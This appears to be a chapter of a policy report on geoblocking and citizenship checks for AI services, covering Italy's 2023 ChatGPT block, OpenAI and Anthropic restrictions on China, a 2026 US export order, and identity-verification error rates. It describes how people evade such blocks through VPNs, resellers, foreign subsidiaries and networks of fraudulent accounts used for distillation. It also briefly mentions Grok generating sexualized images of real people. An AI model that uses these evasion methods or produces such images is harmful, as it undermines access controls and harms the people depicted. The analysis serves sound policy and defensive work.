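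Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but the company has to decide what to do when they conflict. Suppose a service has 10 million users inside the permitted country, and that the IP address, billing country and phone number each wrongly point abroad for 2% of them. If the errors are independent and the company blocks anyone with at least one foreign result, it shuts out 5.9% of these users, or about 590,000 people. If it blocks only people with three foreign results, it shuts out about 80. But then a user abroad can get in with just one domestic result, which a VPN can supply.

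In practice the errors would overlap, because a recent immigrant may have both a foreign card and a foreign phone number. The strict rule would then block fewer than 590,000 permitted users, and the lenient rule would block more than 80. The company could not combine signals for many free accounts, because it may know only an email address and the IP address of the latest request.

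## What happened when AI services were blocked by country

Governments and companies have restricted AI services by country several times since 2023, and each time some people got around the restriction. These cases involve people who hide their location, whom accuracy tests of location databases mostly leave out. The number who succeeded is rarely known, because someone who evades a block well looks like an ordinary customer in a permitted country.

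### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On March 20, 2023, ChatGPT had a data breach involving users' conversations and subscribers' payment information. Ten days later, the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an urgent order against OpenAI. According to Garante Privacy (2024), the authority objected that ChatGPT gave out inaccurate personal data and did not check users' ages, although the service was meant for people over 13. It also saw no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train the model.

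The order told OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data immediately, according to AGI's *Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). It didn't mention blocking a website, but ChatGPT can't answer a question without processing what the user typed, so OpenAI shut out users in Italy. News reports referred to "Italian users", while Liguori and Foco's legal summary, *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (2023), refers to services in Italian territory. A block by location fits the legal summary's wording because it applies regardless of citizenship.

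The block was in place by April 1, two days after the order. The authority's president had issued the order alone, and its board confirmed it on April 8, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). The Garante then gave OpenAI until April 30 to make changes, including changes to what it told users and its legal basis for using their data, according to Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT*. OpenAI responded to the demands, and ChatGPT came back on April 28.

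GitHub Copilot, which also ran on OpenAI's technology, kept working in Italy throughout. The order named ChatGPT, and programmers who lost access to it could still get code from an OpenAI model through another company's product.

### What Italian programmers did during the block

GitHub publicly records much of what programmers do on it, so economists could use those records to look for the block's effects. They compared the change in Italian users' activity with the change among users in nearby countries over the same days. Anything that affected all the countries equally, such as a holiday, should then cancel out.

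*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared about 1,800 users in Italy with 6,400 in Austria and France. It reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days after the block and then recovered.

That figure refers only to software releases, meaning finished versions that others can download, and only to users who listed an employer or other organization. Their chance of publishing a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, about half the usual 2.4%. Three broader measures of their activity showed no significant change, nor did any of the four measures for users who listed no organization. One significant result in eight is weak evidence, because if the block had no effect and the tests were independent, there would still be about a one in three chance of getting at least one.

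A year later, the same economists replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which used more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and looked at the four working days before and after the block began. This time they found no significant effect on overall output. Italian users closed fewer reported problems in their software, but less experienced programmers became slightly more productive. ChatGPT may have been giving beginners faulty code that took time to fix, or distracting them.

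A third study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), covers all four weeks of the block. It followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the block until four weeks after it. Italian users' output fell by 6.4% during the block and then returned to about its earlier level. The fall was 8.7% in the first week, but the margins of error are too wide to tell whether the effect faded after that.

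Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether a user did any productive work on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted how much. A programmer who went from five contributions a day to four would affect only the second measure. The two studies also used different comparison countries. The longer study is the better guide to a block that lasts for weeks, and it suggests that many Italian programmers lost some productivity.

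This evidence doesn't show how many Italian programmers evaded the block, because different rates of evasion could produce the same 6.4% average fall in output in the GitHub records. Suppose that 40% of them (an invented figure) had been using ChatGPT. If none of those users evaded the block, they lost an average of 16% of their output. If half of them evaded it, the other half lost an average of 32%.

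### Searches and downloads are not proof of evasion

Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked directly for signs that Italians were working around the block. They used data from the other EU countries to estimate how often Italians would have searched Google for VPNs without the block. On Monday, April 3, the first working day after the block began, searches were 52.2 points above that estimate. Over the week, they averaged 20.6 points above it.

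These points come from Google Trends, which scores searches relative to their own peak. They don't measure the share of all Italian searches that were about VPNs, and they can't be converted into a number of people.

The extra searches faded over the next three days. Kreitmeir and Raschky think users had found a way to access ChatGPT and no longer needed to search. But people who gave up or decided they could manage without it for a while would also have stopped searching.

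Better evidence comes from Tor, a free network that hides a user's IP address by passing traffic through several other computers. In Italy, use of Tor's ordinary entry points barely changed, but use of its unlisted ones, which are harder for a website or a government to recognize, rose by about 10% over the week. These figures reflect people using a tool and not just reading about it, although they don't show which websites those people visited. The researchers had no daily figures for VPN use, which would have been more informative because a VPN is the more obvious choice for someone who only wants to reach a chatbot.

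The UK ran into the same measurement problem outside AI. On July 25, 2025, it began requiring pornography sites and some other services to check that users were adults, and VPN apps soon rose to the top of the country's app-store charts. An adult who doesn't want to show identification to a pornography site has as much reason to install a VPN as a 15-year-old does, so the rise doesn't establish that children evaded the law en masse, although many people read it that way. Download figures also include people who never use the app and leave out anyone who already had a VPN.

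A site can't count the visitors who successfully evade its block, because if it could detect them, it could have blocked them. For example, it would have to know that a visitor who seemed to be in the Netherlands was really a child in Leeds.

### OpenAI and China

OpenAI publishes a list of the countries it serves and says that anyone who uses its API from elsewhere risks losing their account. China, Russia and Iran have never been on the list. In ChatGPT's early days, new users needed both an IP address and a phone number from a permitted country.

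Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, tested whether country blocks kept ChatGPT out of scientific research. They took abstracts that scientists had written before ChatGPT existed, had ChatGPT polish them, and trained a classifier to tell the two versions apart. ChatGPT's versions used words such as "delve" and "intricate" unusually often. The researchers then ran the classifier on preprints, papers that scientists post before journal review.

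By August 2023, the classifier flagged about 22% of preprints from China and 11% of those from countries where ChatGPT was permitted. No major Chinese chatbot was open to the general public until the end of that month, so Chinese researchers had few legal alternatives. Before ChatGPT's release, the classifier had wrongly flagged between 2% and 5% of preprints from both groups of countries, so a bias against Chinese authors' English can't explain the gap.

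The block failed to keep ChatGPT out of Chinese laboratories. It may still have reduced use, because researchers who publish in a second language probably want writing help more than most. Bao and colleagues compared Asian countries where English is not an official language and found that use was still about 2 percentage points higher where OpenAI prohibited ChatGPT. This check is reasonable but not conclusive, since Chinese and South Korean researchers differ in more than their access to ChatGPT. The paper also acknowledges that scientists may be better than most people at finding workarounds.

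Meanwhile, OpenAI appears to have been answering API requests from developers in unsupported countries despite its own rules, according to *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere*. In June 2024 it warned developers in China that it would start blocking this traffic on July 9. The Chinese companies Alibaba and Zhipu AI quickly invited those developers to switch to their models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Taking Steps to Block China’s Access to Its AI Tools*.

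The warnings also reached developers who were trying to obey the rules. The Decoder's *OpenAI to restrict API access for unsupported countries in July* describes one who had several API keys for different projects and had tried to block users in the unsupported countries. OpenAI still detected traffic from those countries, and the developer couldn't work out which key it was coming through. Fixing the problem would have required combining OpenAI's information about the traffic with the developer's information about the end users.

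People can also get access through unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 services that sold access to models such as GPT-5 regardless of the buyer's location. Code from 187 research papers used these services, and most of the researchers who wrote those papers worked in places where access is restricted, such as China. The operators of 15 of the services didn't reveal their identities.

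Customers often seem to have received a different model from the one they paid for. The researchers tested 24 connections to named models sold by three of the services, and 11 failed a check that the model was the one advertised. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's own API and about 37% through the resellers.

Counting the resellers' customers would therefore overstate successful evasion, because some never reached the blocked model. The results also show that blocked users get less reliable access, which a customer count wouldn't measure. A researcher in Shanghai can buy what looks like GPT-5 but can't be sure which model is answering, and the seller may disappear. Four of the 17 services had closed by the time Zhang and colleagues finished their paper.

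### Why ownership is harder to check than location

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, but Chinese companies kept using it through subsidiaries in other countries. A subsidiary in Singapore has a Singaporean address and may have a Singaporean bank card, so it correctly passes a location check.

In September 2025, Anthropic barred from its services any organization more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions, wherever the organization operates (Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025)). OpenAI had blocked Chinese API traffic a year earlier, so the ownership test was the new part, although Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called this the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China. The change could cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, according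 to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025).

A company can look up an IP address instantly, but a request to an AI model doesn't show who owns the customer. To find out, someone has to get the customer's legal name, look it up in a company register, and identify its owners and then their owners, possibly in several countries. Some registers don't publish shareholders. Ownership can also change overnight without any change to the customer's address, payment card or employees.

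The "more than 50%" test is also harder to apply when ownership passes through several companies. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a software firm in Germany. Multiplying the stakes gives the Chinese company 36% of the German firm, which is below the limit. But it controls the holding company, which controls the German firm, so in practice it can decide what the German firm does. Anthropic's announcement says the rule is about control, which suggests that the German firm is barred, but it doesn't explain how to calculate ownership in cases like this.

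Anthropic could make these checks for its large business customers when they sign a contract, but it couldn't make them for everyone in an evening. The ownership rule also doesn't cover individuals, so it wouldn't have helped with the June 2026 order. For example, the rule allows access for a Chinese citizen who works for an American company, but the order barred it.

### Networks of fraudulent accounts

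On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using Claude to train their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

According to Anthropic, the companies bought access from commercial services that run many accounts and spread requests among them, on Anthropic's API and on cloud platforms. When Anthropic closes an account, another replaces it. One of these services ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

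Individual accounts can look ordinary even when they are part of a large campaign. In June 2026, Anthropic told US senators that people linked to Alibaba had used about 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, according to *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026). That averages 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 per account, which a working programmer could easily match. Anthropic says it found the earlier campaigns by looking across accounts for repetitive prompts, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. A location check on any one account would probably have found nothing wrong.

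The accused companies could also adapt quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

These numbers are Anthropic's accusations against its competitors, and it also uses them to argue for export controls. Nobody outside the company can check the account records behind them, although Anthropic says that in some cases other companies saw the same activity on their own platforms. The numbers cover only what Anthropic detected, so they are more reliable as a minimum than as a measure of the whole problem.

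They are also a poor guide to trends. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), which summarizes another outlet's report, says that by September Anthropic had named seven Chinese labs and traced 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba operation. Evasion may have grown enormously since February, or Anthropic may have become much better at detecting it.

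### Grok's limits on sexualized images

In January 2026, Grok was producing sexualized images of real women and children, and some governments responded with bans and warnings (Kurtenbach, 2026, *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*). On January 14, X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for users everywhere. X also said it would "geoblock" the generation of images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing where such images are illegal, according to the statement DW quotes. The UK was one of those places, according to TechSpot. Only paying subscribers would be able to create or edit images with Grok, X said.

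The Washington Times (2026) reported that free users could still alter pictures the next day by clicking an image and choosing the edit button. This was a failure of the limit on free users and doesn't show whether the geoblock worked. Someone could test the geoblock by sending the same request from a country where the image is illegal and from one where it isn't.

But the same weakness could defeat a geoblock. X had tried a narrower limit shortly before, and TechSpot found that it stopped free users only when they asked for an edit in a public reply to Grok. X's desktop site and phone app still allowed edits, and the separate Grok app hadn't changed. If X checked a user's country in only one of those places, a user in London could get past the check without a VPN. The January 14 statement covered the Grok account and Grok within X but didn't mention the separate app.

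A geoblock is also poorly suited to this kind of harm because it depends on where the user is, while the person in the picture and the people who see it may live elsewhere. Someone in a country without such a law could make an image of a British woman and post it on X, where her colleagues in Britain could find it. If it worked, X's worldwide limit on editing would protect her better than a geoblock would.

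### Is geoblocking useless?

Bao and colleagues concluded that OpenAI's country restrictions had "proven ineffective" in science. Kreitmeir and Raschky wrote in their first paper that such blocks are often ineffective and easy to get around. Whether they are right depends on what the block is meant to achieve.

| Restriction | Main aim | How well it served the aim |
|---|---|---|
| Italy's order on ChatGPT, 2023 | Make OpenAI meet the regulator's privacy demands | Well, since OpenAI responded within four weeks |
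| OpenAI's API block, 2024 | Enforce OpenAI's own list of supported countries | Partly, since unofficial resellers stayed in business |
| Anthropic's ownership rule, 2025 | Keep Claude from companies under Chinese control | Partly, since Anthropic later found labs using fraudulent accounts |
| Grok's image geoblock, 2026 | Follow laws that differ between countries | Unknown, since the published tests covered other limits |

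The Garante wanted OpenAI to change how it handled personal data, and losing most of a national market for a month was a strong incentive. That didn't require keeping every Italian off ChatGPT, and the Garante lifted its order even though some Italians had been looking for ways around the block. A company can meet a duty to stop offering a service in a country even if some people there still use it.

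The US order of June 2026 was much stricter, because even if Anthropic had blocked 95% of foreign users, it could still have faced penalties for the other 5%.

Blocks also stop people who don't care much about using the service. Someone who wanted a recipe from ChatGPT probably wouldn't pay for a VPN and find a foreign phone number. No study has counted these people, because someone who gives up leaves even less evidence than someone who gets through. The fall in Italian programmers' output suggests that a block can also affect people with a professional reason to evade it.

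For an AI lab that wants to copy a model, evading a block costs little compared with training a model from scratch. A partial block is also much less useful against copying than against ordinary use, because a single well-organized lab that gets through can copy the model, even if the block keeps out 99% of the country's population.

Broad blocks can help such a lab hide. The service that ran 20,000 accounts mixed the labs' traffic with requests from unrelated customers, which made the labs harder to detect. At least some of those customers were probably ordinary people who couldn't buy access legally. If Anthropic sold to them directly, the resellers would earn less and have less ordinary traffic to mix with the labs' requests, but Anthropic would then be serving a country it has excluded on national security grounds.

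A country block is therefore a reasonable emergency measure when the danger comes from widespread casual use, as when a chatbot gives teenagers harmful advice in a language its safeguards handle badly. It is a poor measure against a few capable attackers, because a group that already holds thousands of accounts in permitted countries wouldn't lose access.

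## Identity checks and the problem of establishing citizenship

Blocking everyone outside the United States would not have satisfied the June 2026 order, even if a company could locate every user perfectly, including those using VPNs, because the order also covered foreigners inside the country.

The Pew Research Center estimated that about 28 million people living in the United States in 2023 were not citizens. About 12 million of them were lawful permanent residents (green-card holders), whom US export rules don't treat as foreign. The order barred the remaining 16 million or so, apart from any refugees, whom the rules also exempt. Even a perfect location check would have admitted these 16 million people. If one in ten of them used Claude (an invented share), the check would have let in about 1.6 million people it should have kept out.

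It would also have shut out Americans abroad. The Federal Voting Assistance Program, a Pentagon office that helps them vote, estimated that there were 4.4 million in 2022, while the State Department has used a figure of about 9 million. Refusing them access wouldn't have broken the order, so only giving access to people it barred could have led to penalties.

### Whom the rules treat as foreign

If an engineer in Boston shows a controlled design to a French colleague, US law can treat this as an export to France, even though the design stays in the country. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". Section 734.13 of the export regulations covers releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, according to *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls.

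The Bureau of Industry and Security treats "foreign person", the term in the government's letter, and "foreign national", the term in Anthropic's statement, as synonyms. Neither includes US citizens, permanent residents or certain protected people, such as refugees. Tourists, students and visiting researchers count as foreign, according to the bureau's *Deemed Exports FAQs*.

| Person | Foreign under the export rules? | Country the export would count as going to |
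|---|---|---|
| French engineer in Boston on a work visa | Yes | France |
| The same engineer with a green card | No | None |
| Syrian with asylum in Chicago | No | None |
| Citizen of both the US and France, living in Boston | No | None |
| Canadian citizen born in China, in Seattle on a work visa | Yes | Canada, if Canadian citizenship came last |

A website that asked "Are you a US citizen?" would therefore turn away millions of green-card holders for no legal reason.

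For people with ties to several foreign countries, their most recent citizenship or permanent residence generally determines which country a release counts as an export to, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. The separate rules for weapons technology are stricter. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, they treat a release as an export to every country where the person holds or has held citizenship or holds permanent residence. Under those rules, the Canadian in Seattle would count as both Canadian and Chinese.

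A Canadian passport doesn't list the holder's other citizenships or the sequence in which they were acquired. This didn't matter in June, because the order covered foreigners from every country, but it would matter a great deal for a narrower order aimed at, say, Chinese and Russian nationals.

Some federal rules define the group differently. A Justice Department rule counts "any person in the United States" as a US person, along with Americans anywhere, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation, *United States person or U.S. person*. An order written that way would have been much easier to follow, because a location check would have handled most users. Only Americans, permanent residents and refugees who were abroad would have had to prove their status.

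### Does answering a prompt count as an export?

Lawyers disagree about whether Commerce had the power to restrict access to a hosted model in this way. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write, but excludes object code, which computers run. Under the rule, a "release" means letting a foreigner inspect something in a way that reveals technology or source code, or passing either on in speech or writing. Someone who asks Fable 5 a question gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or code, so the Harvard Law Review called it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release.

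The bureau had taken the narrower view for years. Mayer Brown cites advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which the bureau found that remote use of cloud software was not an export. This applied as long as users couldn't download the software and received no code, license key or controlled technology, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

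In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let the bureau regulate remote access, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Mayer Brown takes this as a sign that lawmakers thought the bureau lacked that power. That reading is reasonable, though legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power an agency may already have.

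Commerce's best argument may be that distillation lets a lab copy much of a model without seeing its weights. Harvard Law Review replies that engineers can also reconstruct source code from object code, with difficulty, yet the rule still excludes object code. This reply is stronger for a student in Lyon who asks for help with an essay than for a lab running thousands of fraudulent accounts, because the lab is extracting something valuable. The June order did not distinguish between the two.

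Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, described three things that such a control might cover. A control on the weights would have affected only foreign employees with access to them, because customers never receive the weights. Rozenshtein warned that this could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. A control on dangerous outputs, such as working attack code, would have depended on Anthropic's classifiers. Only a control on all use of the model, which the letter appeared to impose, would have required Anthropic to know every user's status.

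The legal question also affects how useful geoblocking is. If a court decided that a prompt from a foreigner in Boston was not a deemed export but that an answer sent to Paris was an ordinary export, the order would restrict access only by location. Anthropic could then have started with a database of IP addresses.

### What could prove citizenship online

No common online check establishes exactly what the order required. The delays in this table are engineering estimates for checking one user after the company has built the system.

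| Evidence | Who has it | What it proves | Main errors | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | Everyone | What the user claims | Lies and misunderstandings | Seconds |
| Driver's license | Most US adults | Identity, but usually not citizenship | Forgeries, bad photos, failed face matches | Minutes |
| Passport chip | About half of Americans, and many foreigners | Citizenship of the country that issued it | Refuses permanent residents and citizens without passports | Minutes |
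| Government database | Most people with a Social Security number | The status on record | Outdated records and mistaken matches | Seconds, or days if staff must investigate |

A company can start asking users to declare their citizenship on its login page within hours, and most people probably answer such questions honestly. But the company may not be able to rely on an answer that conflicts with other information it has. The export regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness from conscious disregard of known facts. A company that accepted a user's claim to be American while its records showed a French passport would have trouble claiming ignorance.

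Driver's licenses are the most familiar form of identification in the United States, but they are weak evidence of citizenship. States issue them to foreign students and workers, and some issue them to people without legal immigration status. A license that meets the federal REAL ID standard shows that the holder was in the country lawfully when it was issued, but many people whom the order barred were also there lawfully. Five states, including New York and Michigan, also offer an "enhanced" license that only US citizens can get.

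A passport with a chip is much better evidence. The user photographs the printed page, and the app uses details such as the passport number and date of birth to unlock the chip. The phone reads the holder's name, nationality and photograph, along with a digital signature from the government that issued the passport. If someone has altered the data, the signature no longer matches. The app then compares the chip's photograph with a live image of the user's face to catch people using somebody else's passport.

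Scanning a passport chip with a phone works well for an American who has a passport and a suitable phone. It fails for a French engineer with a green card, whose passport shows French nationality but not US permanent residence. The green card has no comparable chip, so the company would have to inspect a photo of it. A foreign passport also doesn't rule out US citizenship. Someone with both French and US citizenship might scan the French passport because it was easier to find.

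The US government has a database for checking immigration status and citizenship, called SAVE, but only government agencies can use it, so Anthropic couldn't have used it to check its users on June 12. Even with permission, the company would have needed details such as Social Security numbers, which a chatbot company ordinarily has no reason to collect.

### How often the checks go wrong

The General Services Administration, which runs the government's Login.gov service, tested five commercial products that compare a photo ID with a selfie. One of the better products wrongly rejected about 10.5% of the 3,991 participants. Two products performed evenly across demographic groups, and another rejected Black participants and those with darker skin more often. The Department of Homeland Security has run trials that test document checks, face matching and the detection of fake faces separately.

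These trials are useful because they included real users' problems, such as blurry photos and old license pictures. But they tested whether someone was the person on the document. Even a check that made no errors could confirm that a Texas driver's license belonged to a user without establishing whether that user was a US citizen.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology revised its digital identity guidelines in 2025. For remote face matching, they call for software that wrongly matches two people at most once in 10,000 comparisons and wrongly rejects the right person at most once in 100. Even with a product that meets both targets, far more than 1% of applicants can fail to get through, because people can also fail the document check or give up. The guidelines leave it to others to decide who is eligible for a particular service.

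SAVE checks citizenship, but it relies partly on Social Security records, which may not show that an immigrant has become a citizen. In 2006, the Social Security Administration's inspector general estimated that about 3.3 million people listed in its records as foreigners had since become citizens. The figure is old, but people still naturalize through a different agency and don't always update their Social Security record.

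In 2025, Texas ran its list of more than 18 million registered voters through SAVE, which flagged 2,724 as possible noncitizens. Travis County officials found that about a quarter of the 97 people flagged there had already given the state proof of citizenship. The share of all voters wrongly flagged was far smaller, since SAVE flagged only about one in 6,600. When nearly everyone on a list is a citizen, even rare mistakes can make up a large share of the flagged names. An AI service with users all over the world would have a very different mix of citizens and noncitizens, so the Texas figures can't be used to predict its error rate.

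### Checking 100 million users

Small error rates add up across many users. A hypothetical service has 100 million users, of whom 25 million are eligible under an order like the one in June. It checks everyone's citizenship, wrongly rejecting 1% of eligible users and wrongly accepting 1% of ineligible ones.

| Group | Users | Correct result | Wrong result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 25 million | 24.75 million admitted | 250,000 refused |
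| Not eligible | 75 million | 74.25 million refused | 750,000 admitted |

The check is right for 99% of users but still admits 750,000 people whom the order bars. To admit fewer than 1,000, it would have to wrongly accept fewer than one in 75,000 ineligible users. If it wrongly refused 10.5% of eligible users, as the product in the government trial did, it would shut out about 2.6 million eligible people instead of 250,000.

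Most ineligible users probably wouldn't try to pass the check. Suppose only 2% of them did, or 1.5 million people. If the check wrongly accepted 1% of them, 15,000 would get in. But people who borrow a cousin's passport are harder to catch than people who show their own foreign passport, and if the check missed 10% of them, 150,000 would get in. A company therefore can't use tests on honest volunteers to predict how many foreigners it will admit.

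Time is a further problem. If the system can process 200,000 checks an hour, checking all 100 million users takes 500 hours, or about 21 days. Checking only the 25 million who are eligible takes 125 hours, or about five days. If 5% of those also need a person to review their documents for 10 minutes, 2,000 reviewers would need 13 eight-hour shifts to finish the 1.25 million cases.

A company can obey an order before it finishes these checks by suspending the model for everyone and readmitting users as they pass. The withdrawal then takes no longer than an ordinary one, but eligible users wait hours or weeks, depending on their place in the queue. This only works if the company has already built the verification system and hired the reviewers.

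### Identity checks that AI companies already use

Since April 2025, OpenAI has required some organizations to verify themselves before using certain advanced models through its API. One person submits a government ID from a country that OpenAI supports, and each ID can verify only one organization every 90 days. In February 2026, OpenAI also began verifying individuals who wanted fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work.

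Anthropic checks identities in its Cyber Verification Program. In 2026 it also began asking some Claude users for a photo ID and a live selfie. An outside firm, Persona, checks them.

These checks discourage people from opening hundreds of fake accounts and give the company someone to hold responsible for misuse. They don't separate Americans from foreigners, because a French user with a genuine French ID should pass. OpenAI's organization check also identifies only one person, who may share access with 500 colleagues of many nationalities.

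Anthropic could have used its identity checks to find some eligible users, since a scanned US passport is good evidence of citizenship. But it had asked only some users for ID, and many of them would have used a driver's license, which generally doesn't prove citizenship. A company that wanted to be ready for another order could ask users for permission to record whether they had shown proof of being a US person.

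### Could Anthropic have kept the models on for some users?

Anthropic could not have built a citizenship check for all of Fable 5's users on the night of the order. Narrower arrangements were more realistic for Mythos 5, which only a limited group of organizations used.

| Arrangement | On the night of June 12 | With more time |
|---|---|---|
| Business customers vouch for their staff | Perhaps for a few Mythos 5 partners with staff lists ready | Days or weeks for large customers |
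| Separate tier for verified US persons | No | Months |
| Government licenses | Only if Commerce had been willing to grant one immediately | Weeks for an approved list |

Employers can establish who their workers are much more easily than Anthropic can. US employers must complete a Form I-9 for each new hire, on which the employee states whether they are a citizen, a permanent resident or another kind of worker. Federal law limits other uses of the form, so employers would have to ask again for export purposes. Defense contractors often do this already, because the weapons rules require them to keep certain technology from foreigners.

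While the models were still offline, Hengesbaugh, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, advised US companies to know which team members could keep using a model if a developer were able to offer it only to US nationals (*US government order forces commercial suspension of two frontier AI models*).

A list of names would not have been enough. Suppose a bank has a coding assistant that sends every request to Mythos 5 with the same API key, and 40 of its 400 programmers are foreign. The bank has to block those 40 inside its own software, because Anthropic can't tell from the key which programmer sent a request. It also has to find any automated agents that pass the model's answers to them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that companies might need controls on internal tools and agents as well as on direct logins.

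A bank with a small security team, all of them US citizens, could perhaps have limited access to that team in an evening by giving it a new key and cancelling the old one. Anthropic would still have had to take the bank's word and accept the penalties if the bank was wrong, and it had little reason to take that risk for one evening of access.

A separate tier for verified US persons is feasible with more preparation. Amazon has run a cloud region called GovCloud since 2011, and it requires the person responsible for each account to be a US person. Customers control which of their own users get access, so GovCloud relies partly on businesses to vouch for people. An AI company could sell a similar tier to businesses first and add individuals with passports later.

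The letter offered a licensing route, telling Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license", according to News Times. Applying separately for each foreign user would have been impractical, but Commerce could have issued one license for a group. The wait would then have depended on officials, and Lutnick reportedly wanted the models offline that night.

Two weeks later, Commerce adopted a narrower arrangement by approving a list of organizations for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Tech Policy Press.

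A list like that would have been possible much sooner, since Anthropic already knew who its Mythos 5 partners were. If the government had sent one with the original letter, Anthropic could have kept the model running for those partners and removed everyone else. The government's choice of rule therefore hindered selective access to Mythos 5 more than the lack of a citizenship check did. For Fable 5, suspending everyone was the only safe way to comply that night.

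### Privacy and discrimination

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles. Linking those conversations to a passport makes a data breach much more harmful and could discourage people from asking for help. In October 2025, Discord, a messaging service, said a breach at a contractor might have exposed ID photos of about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted them to prove their age.

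A company can reduce the risk by checking the document, recording whether the user is a US person, and deleting everything else. It could also have an outside firm do the check and pass on only the answer. But a regulator may later ask how the company knew that a particular user was eligible, and a company that has deleted the evidence can only describe its procedure. Export rules written for this purpose could resolve the conflict by accepting a record that the check took place.

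A passport requirement would also block citizens who don't have passports. A 2023 survey for the Brennan Center for Justice and other groups found that about 21 million voting-age citizens couldn't readily produce documents proving their citizenship. Accepting several kinds of proof would help, but birth certificates have no photograph and are hard to check remotely, so each alternative adds work and new ways to cheat.

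Asking for too much proof can also break the law. In 2023, General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that the company's export compliance checks discriminated against noncitizen workers, partly by asking permanent residents for a foreign passport they didn't need to show. A company rushing to sort its staff by citizenship overnight could easily make the same mistake.

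The order would also have divided colleagues by citizenship. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the deemed-export controls "just absurd", according to the law firm Steptoe.

The case for restricting access by citizenship is convincing for a few secrets that a few people need to see, but much less convincing for a general-purpose model. Defenders of such controls can argue that governments already restrict weapons designs this way, and that a spy in Boston can do as much damage as one abroad. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, was among those who agreed with the administration about the danger, according to Steptoe. But a citizenship rule for a general-purpose model bars millions of people with harmless uses and admits any American who wants to attack a power grid. Vetting the people who want the dangerous capabilities would be fairer and probably safer, and far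 fewer users would have to hand over documents.

### Export rules since June

A US export rule on remote access to computing power, which took effect on November 19, 2026, applies based on where a customer company has its headquarters. Exporters need a license for advanced chips if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides large amounts of computing to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

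The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centers and chip exporters to investigate who owns or controls their customers. A Beijing company's subsidiary in Singapore would count toward the limit, but a Chinese citizen working for a Boston company would not. Checking ownership is slow, but a data center has far fewer customers than a chatbot and can finish the check before signing a contract.

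According to Wiley, the rule narrows but doesn't abandon the bureau's old position that remote access is not an export. The rule also formally removes an export category for AI model weights, which the Biden administration created in January 2025 and the government never enforced. Commerce therefore has less written law on models than it had in June, and it has not settled whether answering a foreigner's prompt is an export.

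Mayer Brown suggested in June that the bureau could place models above a stated technical threshold in a temporary control category, so developers would know in advance what concerned the government. A developer that knew its next model would cross the threshold could sign up verified organizations before launch and have a list ready if another letter arrived at short notice.
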